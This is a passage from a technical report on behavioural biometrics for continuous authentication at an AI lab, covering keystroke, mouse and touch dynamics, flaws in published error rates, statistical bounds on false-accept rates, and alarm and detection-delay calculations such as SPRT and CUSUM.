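A mouse or trackpad reports changes in the pointer's position many times a second, along with every click and scroll. Mouse-dynamics systems divide this stream into movements, for example wherever the pointer stops or the user clicks. They then calculate much the same features as for a swipe, such as speed and curvature. They can also measure how long the user holds the button down, the time between the two clicks of a double click, and the pause between reaching a target and clicking it.

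A single mouse movement is weak evidence of identity because it depends on the task as well as the person. The position of a button on the screen largely determines where the pointer travels, and almost everyone slows down for a small target. A system therefore has to combine many movements.

Suppose that one mouse movement gives an EER of 35 per cent, a figure chosen only for illustration. With the same bell curves as in the swipe calculations, combining 19 independent movements would reduce the EER to 5 per cent. But if the scores of different movements had a correlation of just 0.1, the EER would stay above about 11 per cent however many movements were combined. Even 19 movements can take a while to collect, because someone who is reading or typing may hardly touch the mouse for several minutes.

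In *On Mouse Dynamics as a Behavioral Biometric for Authentication* (2011), Jorgensen and Yu raised the more basic objection that differences between participants' computers might explain some of the good results in earlier work. If one person's pointer speed is set twice as high as another's, the same hand movement covers twice as many pixels. A classifier that appears to recognise the person could instead be recognising this setting, the screen size or the model of mouse. Phone studies that mix different phone models have the same problem.

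At a company, this would matter most when an intruder sits down at an unattended machine. The intruder then uses the victim's mouse, screen and settings, so anything the classifier has learned about the equipment makes the intruder look more like the victim.

### How templates age

Typing also changes over time, as people practise, get tired or replace their equipment. *Adaptability of current keystroke and mouse behavioral biometric systems*, a survey by Subash, Song and colleagues, concluded that current approaches cannot adapt as users' behaviour changes.

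*Template Ageing and Longitudinal Verification in Fixed-Text Keystroke Dynamics* (Parkinson, Khan and colleagues, September 2026) measured the effect directly, using recordings of 85 people who typed 40 passwords four times each in each of eight weekly sessions. The passwords were six to 12 characters long, and some had capitals, digits or symbols in place of ordinary letters. Removing incomplete or edited attempts left 94,894 samples.

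The researchers compared four ways of matching new typing to a template. One added up the differences between timings, one used decision trees, and the other two were neural networks, including a recurrent one modelled on TypeNet. They trained the networks on some participants and tested them on others. For each test, they recorded the number of weeks between the template's last week and the week of the new sample, which ranged from zero to seven.

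Error rose with every additional week for all four methods. The most accurate method's equal error rate rose from 14.6 per cent with no gap to 25.5 per cent after seven weeks, and the least accurate method's rose from 27.2 to 37.1 per cent. In the researchers' statistical model, decision errors increased by 1.7 percentage points a week.

The choice of method mattered more than how fast each one aged. With no gap, the best and worst methods were 12.6 points apart, while their deterioration over seven weeks differed by only 2.3 points. Their ranking never changed. Parkinson and colleagues concluded that an organisation can choose a method by its accuracy on fresh data and deal with ageing by re-enrolling people on a schedule. The network modelled on TypeNet was the least accurate of the four, but it was trained on only about 51 people in each round, compared with 68,000 for the original, and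 the researchers had not tuned it.

The figures for a seven-week gap may overstate how fast templates normally age. Only the first and last weeks of the study are seven weeks apart, so the seven-week comparison always uses a template from participants' first session with 40 new passwords. People's typing rhythm probably changes faster while they are still learning the passwords.

Dibya and colleagues saw a different pattern in the 110-day recordings. About two-thirds of the participants showed statistically significant changes in their typing intervals, but the error rate of a simple matcher, similar to the simplest one in the eight-week study, stayed at around 18.5 per cent over 90 days. The participants' templates may have lasted better because they were practising one phrase instead of 40 passwords.

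Both sets of recordings use fixed text, so neither shows how quickly a template of someone's everyday typing goes out of date. One advantage of continuous authentication over a password check is that staff produce new typing every working day, which the system can use to refresh the template. But these updates can also add an impostor's behaviour to the template.

### Moving to another keyboard

An engineer may type on a laptop in a meeting and on a separate keyboard at a desk. The keys differ in size, spacing and resistance, so a template built on one keyboard may not match typing on the other.

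In August 2026, Kaluarachchi and colleagues tested a way to transfer a template between devices, using recordings of 114 people who had typed on both a phone and a tablet. For each person, a small neural network learned to convert phone measurements into the measurements that person would produce on the tablet. The system then trained a classifier on the converted phone data and some real tablet data. Its EER was 14.2 per cent with samples of 150 keystrokes, better than two earlier methods.

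The system still needed an average of about 4,000 keystrokes per person on the new device, a tablet, for training and tuning. This was 60 per cent of the average person's 45 tablet samples. The result shows how difficult the transfer can be, but because both devices were touchscreens, it provides no error rate for someone switching between two physical keyboards.

Acien and colleagues tested whether a network trained on one type of device works for people who use another. Nobody in this test changed keyboards between enrolment and verification. The EER for desktop typing was 2.2 per cent with the network trained on desktops and 21.4 per cent with the one trained on phones. A company should therefore use a network trained on physical keyboards, however it handles individual templates.

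In *Multimodal User Authentication via Keystroke-Triggered Fusion*, Hyakuda and Jing (2026) trained their system on typing from a desktop keyboard and tested it on typing from a laptop on a later day. The mean EER was only 0.53 per cent after three keystrokes. But the typists wore a glove with ten pressure sensors and a motion sensor, and the system did not use hold times or flight times. The experiment had just one authorised user and nine impostors. The result suggests that finger pressure and hand movement, which ordinary keyboards cannot measure, can remain recognisable from one keyboard to another.

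### Code and shell commands

There is little direct evidence about engineers' typing at work. None of the keystroke studies above gives an error rate for people writing code or entering shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer through a text window. *Keystroke Dynamics*, a 2025 survey by Shadman, Wahab and colleagues, classes Linux commands as semi-fixed text, which shares some characteristics with fixed text and some with free text.

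That description suggests commands could be quite informative. An engineer may type "git status", which lists recent changes to a project's files, dozens of times a day, and typing it could become as automatic as typing a password. But collecting enough keystrokes is difficult. The command takes 11, including the Enter key, so filling one of TypeNet's 50-keystroke samples would take five such commands. An engineer can also repeat the previous command by pressing the up arrow and then Enter, which gives the system only two hold times and one flight time.

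Typing code is different again, because code contains many brackets, underscores and other symbols that are rare in English sentences, and programmers often stop to think. Editing software completes long names after a few letters, programmers paste in existing code, and AI tools now write much of the rest.

A template made from emails may therefore be of little use for recognising the same person in a code editor. Dibya and colleagues found that accuracy collapsed between passwords and free text, which supports this concern, although the people and the dataset also differed. A company would be safer enrolling staff during their real work, perhaps with separate templates for prose, code and commands.

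A workplace test would also need impostors who do the same work as the person they are compared with. The Aalto website assigned sentences at random, so the words gave no clue to who was typing. But an engineer who trains models types different commands from one who maintains the network, so a system tested on people with different jobs could score well by recognising the job rather than the person.

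## Why published error rates are too low

Researchers usually test a behavioural biometric by recording everyone first and simulating the system on the recordings, rather than running it while people work. This lets them train a classifier on data that no working system would have, such as swipes the user has not made yet or swipes from the intruder it has to catch. Shortcuts like these make the measured error rates lower than those a company would see in use.

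*FETA*, an Oxford study, measured how much the shortcuts matter in touch dynamics. It reviewed 30 earlier studies, with a median of 40 participants and two sessions each, and found at least one flaw in every one. Its own dataset contains about 1.2 million strokes from 515 people, of whom 470 took part remotely on iPhones over up to 31 days and 45 came in and used three Android phones. This was enough data to run the same system many times, changing one choice at a time. The main experiments used single leftward swipes and a support-vector machine.

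### Impostors with a different phone

Phone models differ in shape, screen resolution and touch sensors. If a study includes several models, the classifier can reject an impostor partly because their phone is a different model from the victim's. This would not help against someone who picks up the victim's own phone. More than a quarter of the reviewed studies mixed phone models without separating them in the analysis.

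The researchers compared people who all had the same phone model with equally large groups drawn from all nine models in the data. The equal error rate (EER) was 11.8 per cent for iPhone 7 users and 8.7 per cent for a mixed group. Across the nine models, mixing lowered the EER by 2.5 to 4.5 percentage points, although for three of them the difference could have been due to chance. The researchers also trained a classifier to identify the phone model from a single swipe, and it was right 44 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for random guessing.

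Differences in equipment may matter less for mouse movement. For a doctoral thesis, *Security Analysis of Behavioural Biometrics for Continuous Authentication*, Eberz (2018) asked volunteers to click on a red rectangle 200 times as it moved around a grid. The EER was 9.2 per cent for people using their own computers and 10.0 per cent for people who all used the same one. This small gap somewhat weakens Jorgensen and Yu's objection that mouse systems recognise the equipment. But the two groups contained different people, which could also have affected the error rates.

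### Training on the future

A deployed system is trained on enrolment data and then has to classify later behaviour. About a fifth of the reviewed studies instead chose their training strokes at random from all of a person's recorded strokes, and another 30 per cent did not explain how they chose them. With random selection, a test stroke may come from the same minute as several training strokes, when the person had the same grip and posture. The classifier is therefore never tested on changes in behaviour that are absent from its training data.

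The *FETA* researchers tried several ways of dividing the recordings of 409 people who had completed at least two sessions:

| Training data | Test data | Mean EER |
|---|---|---|
| First half of one session | Second half of that session | 5.6% |
| Random strokes from all sessions | The remaining strokes | 6.4% |
| Earliest strokes | Later strokes, sometimes from the same session | 8.6% |
| Earlier sessions | Later sessions | 10.1% |

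Only the last row resembles everyday use, where hours or days usually separate enrolment from a takeover. *Evaluating behavioral biometrics for continuous authentication* (Eberz, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2017) found that random selection could cut the measured error rate by up to 81 per cent. The effect was strongest in eye-movement recordings made over longer periods. Random selection hardly changed the results for mouse movement, but those recordings were so short that there was little drift to hide. Dividing the data fairly cannot make up for recording each person only once, as in the Keystroke Verification Challenge.

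### Training on the impostor

Many researchers train the classifier on other people's swipes taken from the same participants who later act as impostors in the test. The classifier has already learned how each impostor swipes and can set its boundary to exclude them, whereas it would not have seen a stranger's swipes before.

Four in five of the reviewed studies trained their models on strokes from the same people they later tested as impostors. This lowers the measured error rate, especially in small studies. With 11 participants, a tenth of the training strokes from people other than the legitimate user come from the impostor being tested, but with more than 101 the share is below 1 per cent. In the *FETA* tests, the practice reduced the equal error rate by 6.9 percentage points in small groups and 0.3 in large ones. With 40 people, the typical size of a study, the reduction was 2.55 points.

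*Biometric Testing Best Practices* (Mansfield and Wayman, 2002) ruled out this practice ten years before the first touch studies. It defined an impostor attempt as one by a person "unknown to the system", and people whose enrolment has influenced other people's templates do not count as unknown. It also recommended that enrolment and testing take place in different sessions, days or even years apart.

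A company is a partial exception. Eberz pointed out that an employer trying to catch staff using each other's machines can realistically record all of them. An AI lab could therefore train its system on every employee's typing, which would make it better at detecting colleagues who use each other's sessions. This would not help against an outsider with a stolen session, so the lab should measure the FAR for colleagues and outsiders separately.

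### The combined effect

Having few participants does not by itself make a touch system look better. In the *FETA* data, the mean EER was 9.14 per cent with 40 people and 8.41 per cent with 400, because a larger group gives the classifier more varied examples of other people's strokes. Small samples do harm indirectly, by increasing the advantage of training on the impostor's data and by making results vary more from person to person.

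Combining strokes is also legitimate, but it makes studies hard to compare. The EER fell from 8.2 per cent with one swipe to 5.9 per cent with two and below 3 per cent with 12. One study in six reported only combined results, so readers can't tell how much of its accuracy came from the method and how much from waiting for more strokes. Waiting also lets an intruder keep working while the system collects strokes.

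The researchers measured the combined effect of the flaws by testing groups of 40 people with two methods, 100 times each. The flawed method mixed phone models, drew training strokes at random and included the impostors in the training data. Its mean EER was 4.9 per cent. The realistic method used only iPhone 7 owners, kept training and test sessions separate and used impostors who were not in the training data. Its mean EER was 13.8 per cent, nearly three times as high.

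The gap of 8.9 points is close to the sum of the separate effects, so correcting only one flaw in a study may still leave more than half of the distortion. The gap was no smaller with three other classifiers, ranging from 9.0 to 10.4 points.

Multiplying every published error rate by three would be a mistake, though, because studies have different flaws and these measurements come from swipes. The researchers expected random training data and known impostors to distort tests of any biometric, including typing, but thought the effect of mixed devices might vary.

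### Choosing the threshold in advance

Even the 13.8 per cent is optimistic, because researchers find the EER from the test scores, whereas a company has to set its threshold before any intruder turns up. When the *FETA* researchers chose the threshold from the training data instead, the error rate rose from 8.7 to 10.2 per cent. That figure does not show whether the system accepted more impostors or rejected more authorised users, which would matter a great deal to a lab.

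The researchers did not list this as a pitfall, because there may be better ways to set a threshold in advance. Commercial certification already requires vendors to do so. Under the *Biometrics Requirements* (2025) of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that certifies products such as fingerprint readers, the vendor must set a threshold to match the FAR it claims and keep it fixed throughout the test.

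### Studies since the review

The newest study in the *FETA* review dates from 2021, and work from 2025 and 2026 avoids only some of the same problems. Parkinson and colleagues did not train on data from the impostors they tested against, and Dibya and colleagues did not train their password check on data recorded after the test data. But that check still relied on the day of the week, which no rule for splitting the data would have prevented. The 2026 study of 150 people recorded only one session per person, so it could not test anyone on a later session.

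The flaws persist partly because suitable data is scarce. In 2022, Georgiev and colleagues looked for public touch datasets in which a group of people had used the same phone model in at least two sessions, with full position, pressure and contact-area readings. Only three of nine qualified. Applying the conditions to one of them, Bioident, reduced it from 71 people to 26. Outsiders can also rarely rerun older studies under fairer rules, because researchers had shared data for only eight of the 30 studies in the *FETA* review and complete code for none.

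### People who always pass

An average error rate also does not show how errors are distributed across impostors. Suppose two systems both have a FAR of 10 per cent. In the first, every impostor has an independent one-in-ten chance of passing each decision, so only one in a thousand passes three in a row. In the second, one impostor in ten always passes and the rest never do. The impostor who always passes can use the victim's session all day, and waiting for more data will not help detect them.

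Eberz and colleagues called errors of the second kind systematic, and found them in many of the 16 datasets they examined. The thesis reports that no impostor in the *Touchalytics* recordings passed for any particular victim more than 40 per cent of the time, so each would probably be rejected before long. In the mouse recordings, it reports a FAR of 100 per cent for about 2 per cent of the pairings of a victim with an impostor. The same rate among 40 colleagues would mean about 31 cases in which one person could take over another's session without the mouse biometric detecting it. A stricter threshold would catch some of them, but would also cause more false rejects.

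Eberz and colleagues measured this pattern with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 if every pairing contributes equally to the false accepts, and close to 1 if a few pairings account for nearly all of them. The value was 0.75 for touch and between 0.86 and 0.89 for mouse movement. *SoK* (2025), a review of systems that recognise people by their effect on Wi-Fi signals, reports a similar problem in some classifiers with excellent average error rates, whose mistakes were concentrated on a few users.

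The coefficient can also mislead. Adding pupil size to an eye-movement system lowered the average error but raised the coefficient, because the remaining errors were more concentrated. Eberz and colleagues warned that features like this can make a system less secure, but the thesis's own figures suggest the opposite. With pupil size added, the EER fell from 17–20 per cent to 7–8 per cent, and the share of pairings in which the impostor always passed fell from 3–9 per cent to 1–2 per cent. A lab would learn more from a count of the pairings that always pass than from the coefficient.

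Concentrated false rejects are less of a worry. Among people who used their own mouse, 18 per cent had all the false rejects. A company could give only those people a different check.

### How many impostors a test needs

A lab guarding model weights might want a FAR of 1 in 10,000. Showing that a system achieves it takes far more data than most studies have. If the true FAR is p, the chance that N independent impostor attempts all fail is (1 − p)ᴺ. The highest FAR still compatible with such a result, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, is the one for which this chance is 5 per cent:

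(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives N × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/N

Demonstrating a false accept rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 independent attempts with no false accepts. If there is one false accept, it takes about 47,000.

Researchers usually get more impostor attempts from a small group by testing each person against everyone else. Forty people form 40 × 39 = 1,560 ordered pairs, since each person can act as an impostor against the 39 others. The table shows the lowest upper bound on the false accept rate that a test with no false accepts could support if every pair were independent.

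| People | Ordered pairs | Lowest upper bound on the FAR |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 380 | 0.8% |
| 40 | 1,560 | 0.2% |
| 50 | 2,450 | 0.12% |
| 174 | 30,102 | 0.01% |

However, the pairs are not independent, because one person with an unusually permissive template can produce false accepts in 39 of them. Forty people can form only 20 pairs with nobody in common, and 20 attempts with no false accepts give an upper bound of 14 per cent. The bound that a 40-person study can support lies between 0.2 and 14 per cent, depending on how much people vary in how easily they pass as others or others pass as them.

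Recording each person for longer does little to solve this. If decisions about the same pair of people have a correlation of 0.25, 100 of them carry about as much information as four independent ones. The extra decisions show more precisely whether those two people resemble each other, but provide no evidence about people outside the study.

The FIDO Alliance's certification rules require 25 test subjects for a FAR of 1 per cent and 245 for 1 in 10,000. If each pair is counted once, 25 subjects form 300 pairs and 245 form 29,890, almost exactly the numbers the 3/N rule requires. The certification rules let up to four fingers of one person count as separate subjects, so 62 people could be enough to test a fingerprint reader at the 1 in 10,000 level, but a typing test has no equivalent shortcut.

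Statistical models can estimate a low FAR from less data. iTeh Standards' *Information technology — Biometric performance estimation methodologies using statistical models* describes two that extrapolate from the most extreme scores to values beyond the range of the test. Both need a sample that includes people who come reasonably close to passing for one another. If no two of the 40 participants type alike, their scores provide little evidence about pairs of people who do.

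### Testing a few dozen authorised people

The number of staff with weight access limits how low a FAR any trial at a lab can support. If a lab tested only the 50 people to whom RAND's SL3 benchmark allows direct access, even a flawless result could not support a FAR much below 0.1 per cent. For the 20 who may copy the weights, the limit would be about 1 per cent.

The lab could recruit more impostors without giving anyone else access to the weights. Suppose 1,000 other employees do similar work on the same type of workstation, and the system compares each of them with 30 authorised people. That makes 30,000 comparisons, but an employee who types like one of the 30 may also type like several others, so counting 1,000 independent impostors is safer. If the system accepts none of them, the lab can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 0.3 per cent of similar people would pass for anyone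 in the group in the same test. The bound would not cover an intruder who deliberately imitates a victim.

A small group is an advantage when the likely impostor is a colleague. With 40 authorised people, the lab can test all 1,560 ordered pairs and find out which ones the system confuses. The lab only needs to tell these people apart, so it doesn't have to generalise to a larger population, but it would have to repeat the test as their behaviour changed or new staff joined. Where two colleagues type too much alike, the lab could set a stricter threshold for them or use a different check.

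## From error rates to alarms and delays

An error rate describes a single decision, but a continuous system makes many. To judge whether a lab could tolerate such a system, it helps to convert the error rates into the number of alarms its security team would receive and the time an intruder would have before being detected.

### Nearly all the alarms are false

Suppose a lab monitors 200 people who have weight access. The system makes one decision a minute for each of them, or 480 in an eight-hour day, and everyone works 250 days a year. That makes 96,000 decisions a day and 24 million a year. With a false-reject rate (FRR) of 1 per cent, the system raises 960 false alarms a day, almost five per person. If each alarm takes an analyst five minutes to check, the lab needs ten analysts working on them full time.

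Now suppose that an intruder takes over one session a year and uses it for 30 minutes, and that each decision catches the intruder 95 per cent of the time. The takeover produces about 28.5 alarms, while the authorised staff produce about 240,000 in the same year. Writing T for a takeover and A for an alarm, Bayes' theorem gives the share of alarms that are real:

P(T | A) = P(T) × P(A | T) / [P(T) × P(A | T) + P(not T) × P(A | not T)]

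P(T) is 30 decisions out of 24 million, or 0.00000125. The numerator is therefore 0.00000125 × 0.95, and the denominator is that same amount plus almost exactly 0.01. The result is about 0.012 per cent, which means that about one alarm in 8,400 is real.

Even a detector that caught the intruder at every decision would raise the share only to 0.0125 per cent, because the authorised staff account for almost all the decisions. People tend to overlook this when they hear that a test is 95 or 99 per cent accurate, a mistake that statisticians call the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) gives the example of a small computer network with 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. A detector that caught both would still need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real.

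Nobody had tested how many false alarms security staff will put up with, so Axelsson turned to studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills. These suggested that most operators stop trusting a device well before half its alarms are false. Axelsson also repeated advice from the 1940s that burglars should tackle an alarm system during normal operation, when the guards are used to false alarms.

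In the 200-person example, the FRR that gives one false alarm a day is 1 in 96,000, or about 0.001 per cent.

| FRR | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 960 | 0.012% |
| 0.1% | 96 | 0.12% |
| 0.01% | 9.6 | 1.2% |
| 0.001% | 1 | 10% |

The last column is optimistic because it assumes that each decision still catches the intruder 95 per cent of the time. Lowering the threshold to reduce false rejects of staff also lets the intruder pass more often. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, the system would catch the intruder in only 39 per cent of decisions at the one-a-day threshold. That would still mean an alarm after two or three minutes on average, but real scores may not follow a bell curve that far from the middle. By the 3/N rule, confirming such a low FRR would take about 288,000 independent decisions with no false rejects.

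The starting figures are also optimistic. An FRR of 1 per cent with a false-accept rate (FAR) of 5 per cent corresponds to an equal error rate (EER) of about 2.4 per cent, but Ayotte, Banavar and colleagues (2020), in *Fast Free-text Authentication via Instance-based Keystroke Dynamics*, measured an EER of 9.7 per cent on the Clarkson II recordings of everyday typing. Each decision used 100 key pairs, or a little under a minute of steady typing. At that error rate, the 200 people would set off about 9,300 false alarms a day.

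Counting alarms one at a time makes the system look worse than it is. The 28 real alarms all come from one account within half an hour, whereas random false alarms would be scattered across 200 accounts. Axelsson acknowledged that the calculation fits less well when a detector is used to find a stolen identity, since such an attack may affect many events. The useful signal is therefore a cluster of rejections. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* makes a related proposal for detectors in general. It analyses policies that build in a waiting time, because acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring signals makes the detector useless.

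### Waiting for several rejections

The simplest way to wait is to put more input into each decision. With one decision every ten minutes, the 200 people would face 9,600 decisions a day, and an FRR of 1 per cent would produce 96 false alarms instead of 960. Each decision should also be more accurate, but only modestly. When Ayotte and colleagues went from 10 to 200 key pairs in their tests, the EER on everyday typing fell from 22.1 to 7.8 per cent. With independent errors and the same bell curves, it would have fallen to about 0.03 per cent.

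Another approach keeps the one-minute decisions but raises an alarm only after three rejections in a row. If the decisions are independent, the chance of wrongly rejecting someone three times running is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million, and the lab would get about one false alarm every ten working days. The intruder would go undetected for 3.3 minutes on average, compared with just over one minute when a single rejection triggers the alarm.

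The multiplication only works if the decisions are independent, but consecutive minutes of typing, like swipes from the same sitting, are not. Suppose the overall FRR is still 1 per cent, but after one false rejection the chance of another in the next minute is 50 per cent. The 960 daily rejections then come in 480 runs, averaging two rejections each. A quarter of the runs last at least three minutes, so the lab gets 120 false alarms a day, more than a thousand times the number the multiplication predicted.

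Waiting also does nothing to expose impostors who pass every time for a particular victim, like those in Eberz's mouse recordings.

### Adding up the evidence

The three-in-a-row rule throws away information, because a single acceptance resets the count however suspicious the minutes around it were. Sequential tests keep a running total of the evidence instead. For each new score x, they calculate

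ℓ = ln(f₁(x) / f₀(x))

where f₁(x) is how likely that score is from an impostor and f₀(x) is how likely it is from the authorised person. The result is positive if the score points to an impostor and negative if it points to the authorised person. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the likelihood ratios, so this too assumes that the scores are independent.

Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) in the 1940s. It adds up the values of ℓ until the total S crosses one of two limits:

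- if S ≥ ln((1 − β)/α), conclude that the user is an impostor;
- if S ≤ ln(β/(1 − α)), conclude that the user is the authorised person.

The lab will tolerate a chance α of a false alarm and a chance β of missing an impostor. With α at 1 in 100,000 and β at 1 in 100, the limits are 11.5 and −4.6. In the 200-person example, where the system passes on only "accept" or "reject", a rejection adds ln(0.95/0.01) = 4.55 and an acceptance adds ln(0.05/0.99) = −2.99. Two acceptances in a row therefore clear the user, and three rejections in a row raise the alarm.

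The SPRT assumes that the same person is present throughout the test, but in a takeover the user changes partway through. If the total kept running, an hour of normal work would bring it down to about −175. An intruder's activity would then take about 42 minutes to bring it back to zero, so a 30-minute takeover would end first.

The cumulative sum (CUSUM) algorithm, which Page proposed, solves this by never letting the total fall below zero:

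Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + ℓₙ)

The system raises an alarm when W passes a threshold. A long period of good behaviour does not offset later behaviour, so W starts close to zero whenever an intruder takes over the session. The table shows a short run with an alarm threshold of 12.

| Minute | At the keyboard | Decision | Evidence added | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Authorised person | Accept | −2.99 | 0 |
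| 2 | Authorised person | Reject | +4.55 | 4.55 |
| 3 | Authorised person | Accept | −2.99 | 1.56 |
| 4 | Intruder | Reject | +4.55 | 6.11 |
| 5 | Intruder | Reject | +4.55 | 10.66 |
| 6 | Intruder | Accept | −2.99 | 7.67 |
| 7 | Intruder | Reject | +4.55 | 12.22 (alarm) |

The false rejection in minute 2 does not set off the alarm, which comes in the intruder's fourth minute. The rule requiring three rejections in a row would not have raised an alarm by then, because the acceptance in minute 6 would have reset its count.

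With decisions as accurate as these, CUSUM rarely gains much, and the average delay is about 3.3 minutes under either rule. It helps more when individual decisions are less accurate. If the FRR stays at 1 per cent but each decision detects the intruder only half the time, three rejections in a row take 14 minutes on average. CUSUM with a threshold of 12 takes about eight minutes, with slightly fewer false alarms. *Sequential analysis in a continuous spin-noise quantum sensor* (2025), a physics paper that reviews the method, cites Lorden's proof that CUSUM has the shortest worst-case average delay for a given limit on how often false alarms occur, provided that the measurements are independent and their distributions before and after the change are known.

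A lab would know the distribution of an engineer's scores from enrolment, but it would have no scores from a future intruder. In *Quickest Intruder Detection for Multiple User Active Authentication*, Perera, Fierrez and Patel (2020) substituted scores from a separate group of people, then tested the system on intruders who were neither in that group nor among the authorised users. They used face images from phone cameras, one every three seconds, and joined each authorised user's video to an intruder's to simulate a takeover.

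On the harder of their two datasets, with one enrolled user and a 2 per cent chance of a false alarm before the intruder appeared, judging each image separately took an average of 73 images, or more than three and a half minutes, to detect the change. The running total took 5.6 images, or 17 seconds. On the easier dataset, both methods needed only about two images. The researchers drew the enrolment images at random from the same recordings they used for testing, which probably made both methods look better than they would in use but should not have favoured either.

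Perera and colleagues also assumed independent scores, but correlated errors affect running totals as well as simple counts. In the 200-person example, the total normally drifts downwards while the authorised person works. But if a bandaged finger or a new keyboard causes the system to reject an engineer more than about 40 per cent of the time, the total drifts upwards and a false alarm becomes almost certain. If one of the 200 people has this problem each working day, the lab can expect at least one false alarm a day, however well the system works for everyone else.

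### Actions before lockout

Detection delay is the time, or the number of actions, between an intruder's first input and the alarm. Readers cannot work it out from FAR and FRR unless they also know how much input goes into each decision. Bours and Mondal (2015), in *Performance evaluation of continuous authentication systems*, pointed out that most supposedly continuous systems are periodic, and recommended that researchers report counts of actions instead of these rates.

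The average number of impostor actions (ANIA) is the number of keystrokes or mouse actions an impostor completes before the system locks them out. The average number of genuine actions (ANGA) is the number the authorised person completes before a wrongful lockout. A good system has a low ANIA and a high ANGA. Shadman and colleagues give formulas for a system that decides after every N actions:

ANIA = N / (1 − FAR)

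ANGA = N / FRR

The first formula holds because an event with probability p takes 1/p independent attempts on average. The system catches the impostor on each block of N actions with probability 1 − FAR, so detection takes an average of 1/(1 − FAR) blocks.

Frequent decisions can make a terrible-looking FAR tolerable. Ayotte and colleagues calculated both counts for decisions based on about 30 keystrokes of everyday typing, at three different thresholds:

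| FAR | FRR | Keystrokes before an impostor's lockout | Keystrokes before a wrongful lockout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0% | 75.5% | 32 | 40 |
| 17.7% | 17.7% | 37 | 169 |
| 73.5% | 0.85% | 113 | 3,483 |

The researchers preferred the last setting. At that setting, the system accepts an impostor in almost three of every four decisions, yet the impostor types only 113 keystrokes on average before being rejected. They judged that a false rejection every 3,483 keystrokes would hardly bother the user. That may be true for someone who writes the occasional email, but someone typing steadily would face one every 19 minutes. If each of the 200 people typed 10,000 keystrokes a day, together they would set off about 570 false alarms a day.

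Bours and Mondal's own systems update a trust score after every action, and the authorised user seems to fare much better in their published results. *Continuous authentication using mouse dynamics* (2013) reports a test on 49 people. Impostors performed 94 mouse actions on average before the system detected them, and it never rejected the authorised person during a full session. In *Context independent continuous authentication using behavioural biometrics* (2015), Mondal and Bours combined typing with mouse movement so that an intruder could not escape detection by using only one device. They recorded 53 people during uncontrolled computer use. For 47 of them, the system took 275 actions on average to detect an impostor and never locked out the authorised person.

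The other six matter to a lab as much as the 47 do. Ayotte and colleagues made a similar point about a keystroke system from the same pair, which detected impostors after 304 keystrokes on average. That result applied to only about 60 per cent of users, and the researchers had tuned the models with data from half the impostors. For everyone else, the system took longer to catch impostors, locked out the authorised person sooner, or both.

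A record of no false rejections also means little without the matching detection delay, since a system that never raises an alarm has the same record. Deutschmann, Nordstrom and Nilsson (2013), in *Continuous Authentication Using Behavioral Biometrics*, reported no false rejections from keystroke dynamics among 99 people over ten weeks. All three worked for BehavioSec, a behavioural biometrics company. According to TypingDNA's *ActiveLock user guide*, the company's commercial typing lock now detects impostors after an average of 50 to 150 characters. The lock's quicker first layer usually prompts for further confirmation, such as a face check, before it locks the screen.

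The ANIA formula also hides impostors who always pass. If a system catches half of all impostors immediately and never catches the rest, its FAR is 50 per cent and the formula gives an ANIA of two blocks. A lab should therefore ask for the full distribution of delays, including how many impostors the system never detected.

### Delay measured in minutes

Action counts are easy to compare between studies, but the damage an intruder can do also depends on time. *Event-Driven Implicit Authentication for Mobile Access Control* (2016) describes a phone system that re-evaluates the user only when something happens on the phone. In one simulated theft, the thief used the phone continuously but not intensively. The system detected the thief after only 29 calculations, but those took 200 minutes to accumulate. A version with a fixed threshold never detected the theft.

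*Continuous Face Authentication on Mobile and Desktop Platforms* (August 2026) measures time directly. It reports how long an unauthorised user stays in before the first lockout, and how long the authorised user works before a false one. The second figure is calculated only from recordings in which a false lockout happened, so a reader also needs the FRR. The first figure excludes recordings in which the device locked before the unauthorised user appeared, which is reasonable because a false alarm would otherwise count as a very fast detection.

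### Just after the user changes

Most tests assume that all the input used in a decision comes from one person. This assumption fails just after a takeover, when it matters most, because the input still includes the authorised person's behaviour as well as the intruder's.

Suppose a system averages the last ten scores and accepts the user if the average is at least 0.6. The authorised person typically scores 0.9 and the intruder 0.3. Each action by the intruder replaces a 0.9 with a 0.3 and lowers the average by 0.06. After five actions the average is 0.6, so the system can reject the intruder only at the sixth. With a window of 20 scores, it would take 11. The longer window has a lower error rate in a conventional test, where all the scores in a window come from one person, but it lets the intruder take more actions before being rejected.

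*FETA* measured this effect with a window of ten swipes, replacing the authorised person's strokes one at a time with an impostor's. With a threshold set in advance from the training data, it found the system "severely insecure" during the first few strokes after the change. Participants took about 14 seconds to make 20 swipes, so ten would take only about seven seconds.

A system can avoid mixed windows by starting a new window after an event that might accompany a change of user, such as a long pause. CUSUM also reduces the problem, because its score cannot fall below zero and so earlier good behaviour cannot build up a reserve. A trust score that can build up a reserve makes the problem worse, because an intruder starts with whatever reserve the authorised person has built up.

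### Whether the alarm comes in time

Ayotte and colleagues cite an average typing speed of 187 characters a minute. At that speed, a 40-character command takes 13 seconds. For each delay above, the table gives the number of such commands an intruder typing steadily could finish before the alarm.

| System | Keystrokes before the alarm | Time | Complete commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| TypingDNA's figure | 50–150 | 16–48 seconds | 1–3 |
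| Ayotte and colleagues, preferred setting | 113 | 36 seconds | 2 |
| Bours and Mondal, keystrokes | 304 | 98 seconds | 7 |
| 200-person example, three rejections in a row | about 620 | 3.3 minutes | 15 |

On average, each of these systems would let at least one command through. If a single command can delete a log, change someone's permissions or start copying a file, the alarm will come too late to prevent it. An intruder who pastes the command instead of typing it needs only two or three keystrokes.

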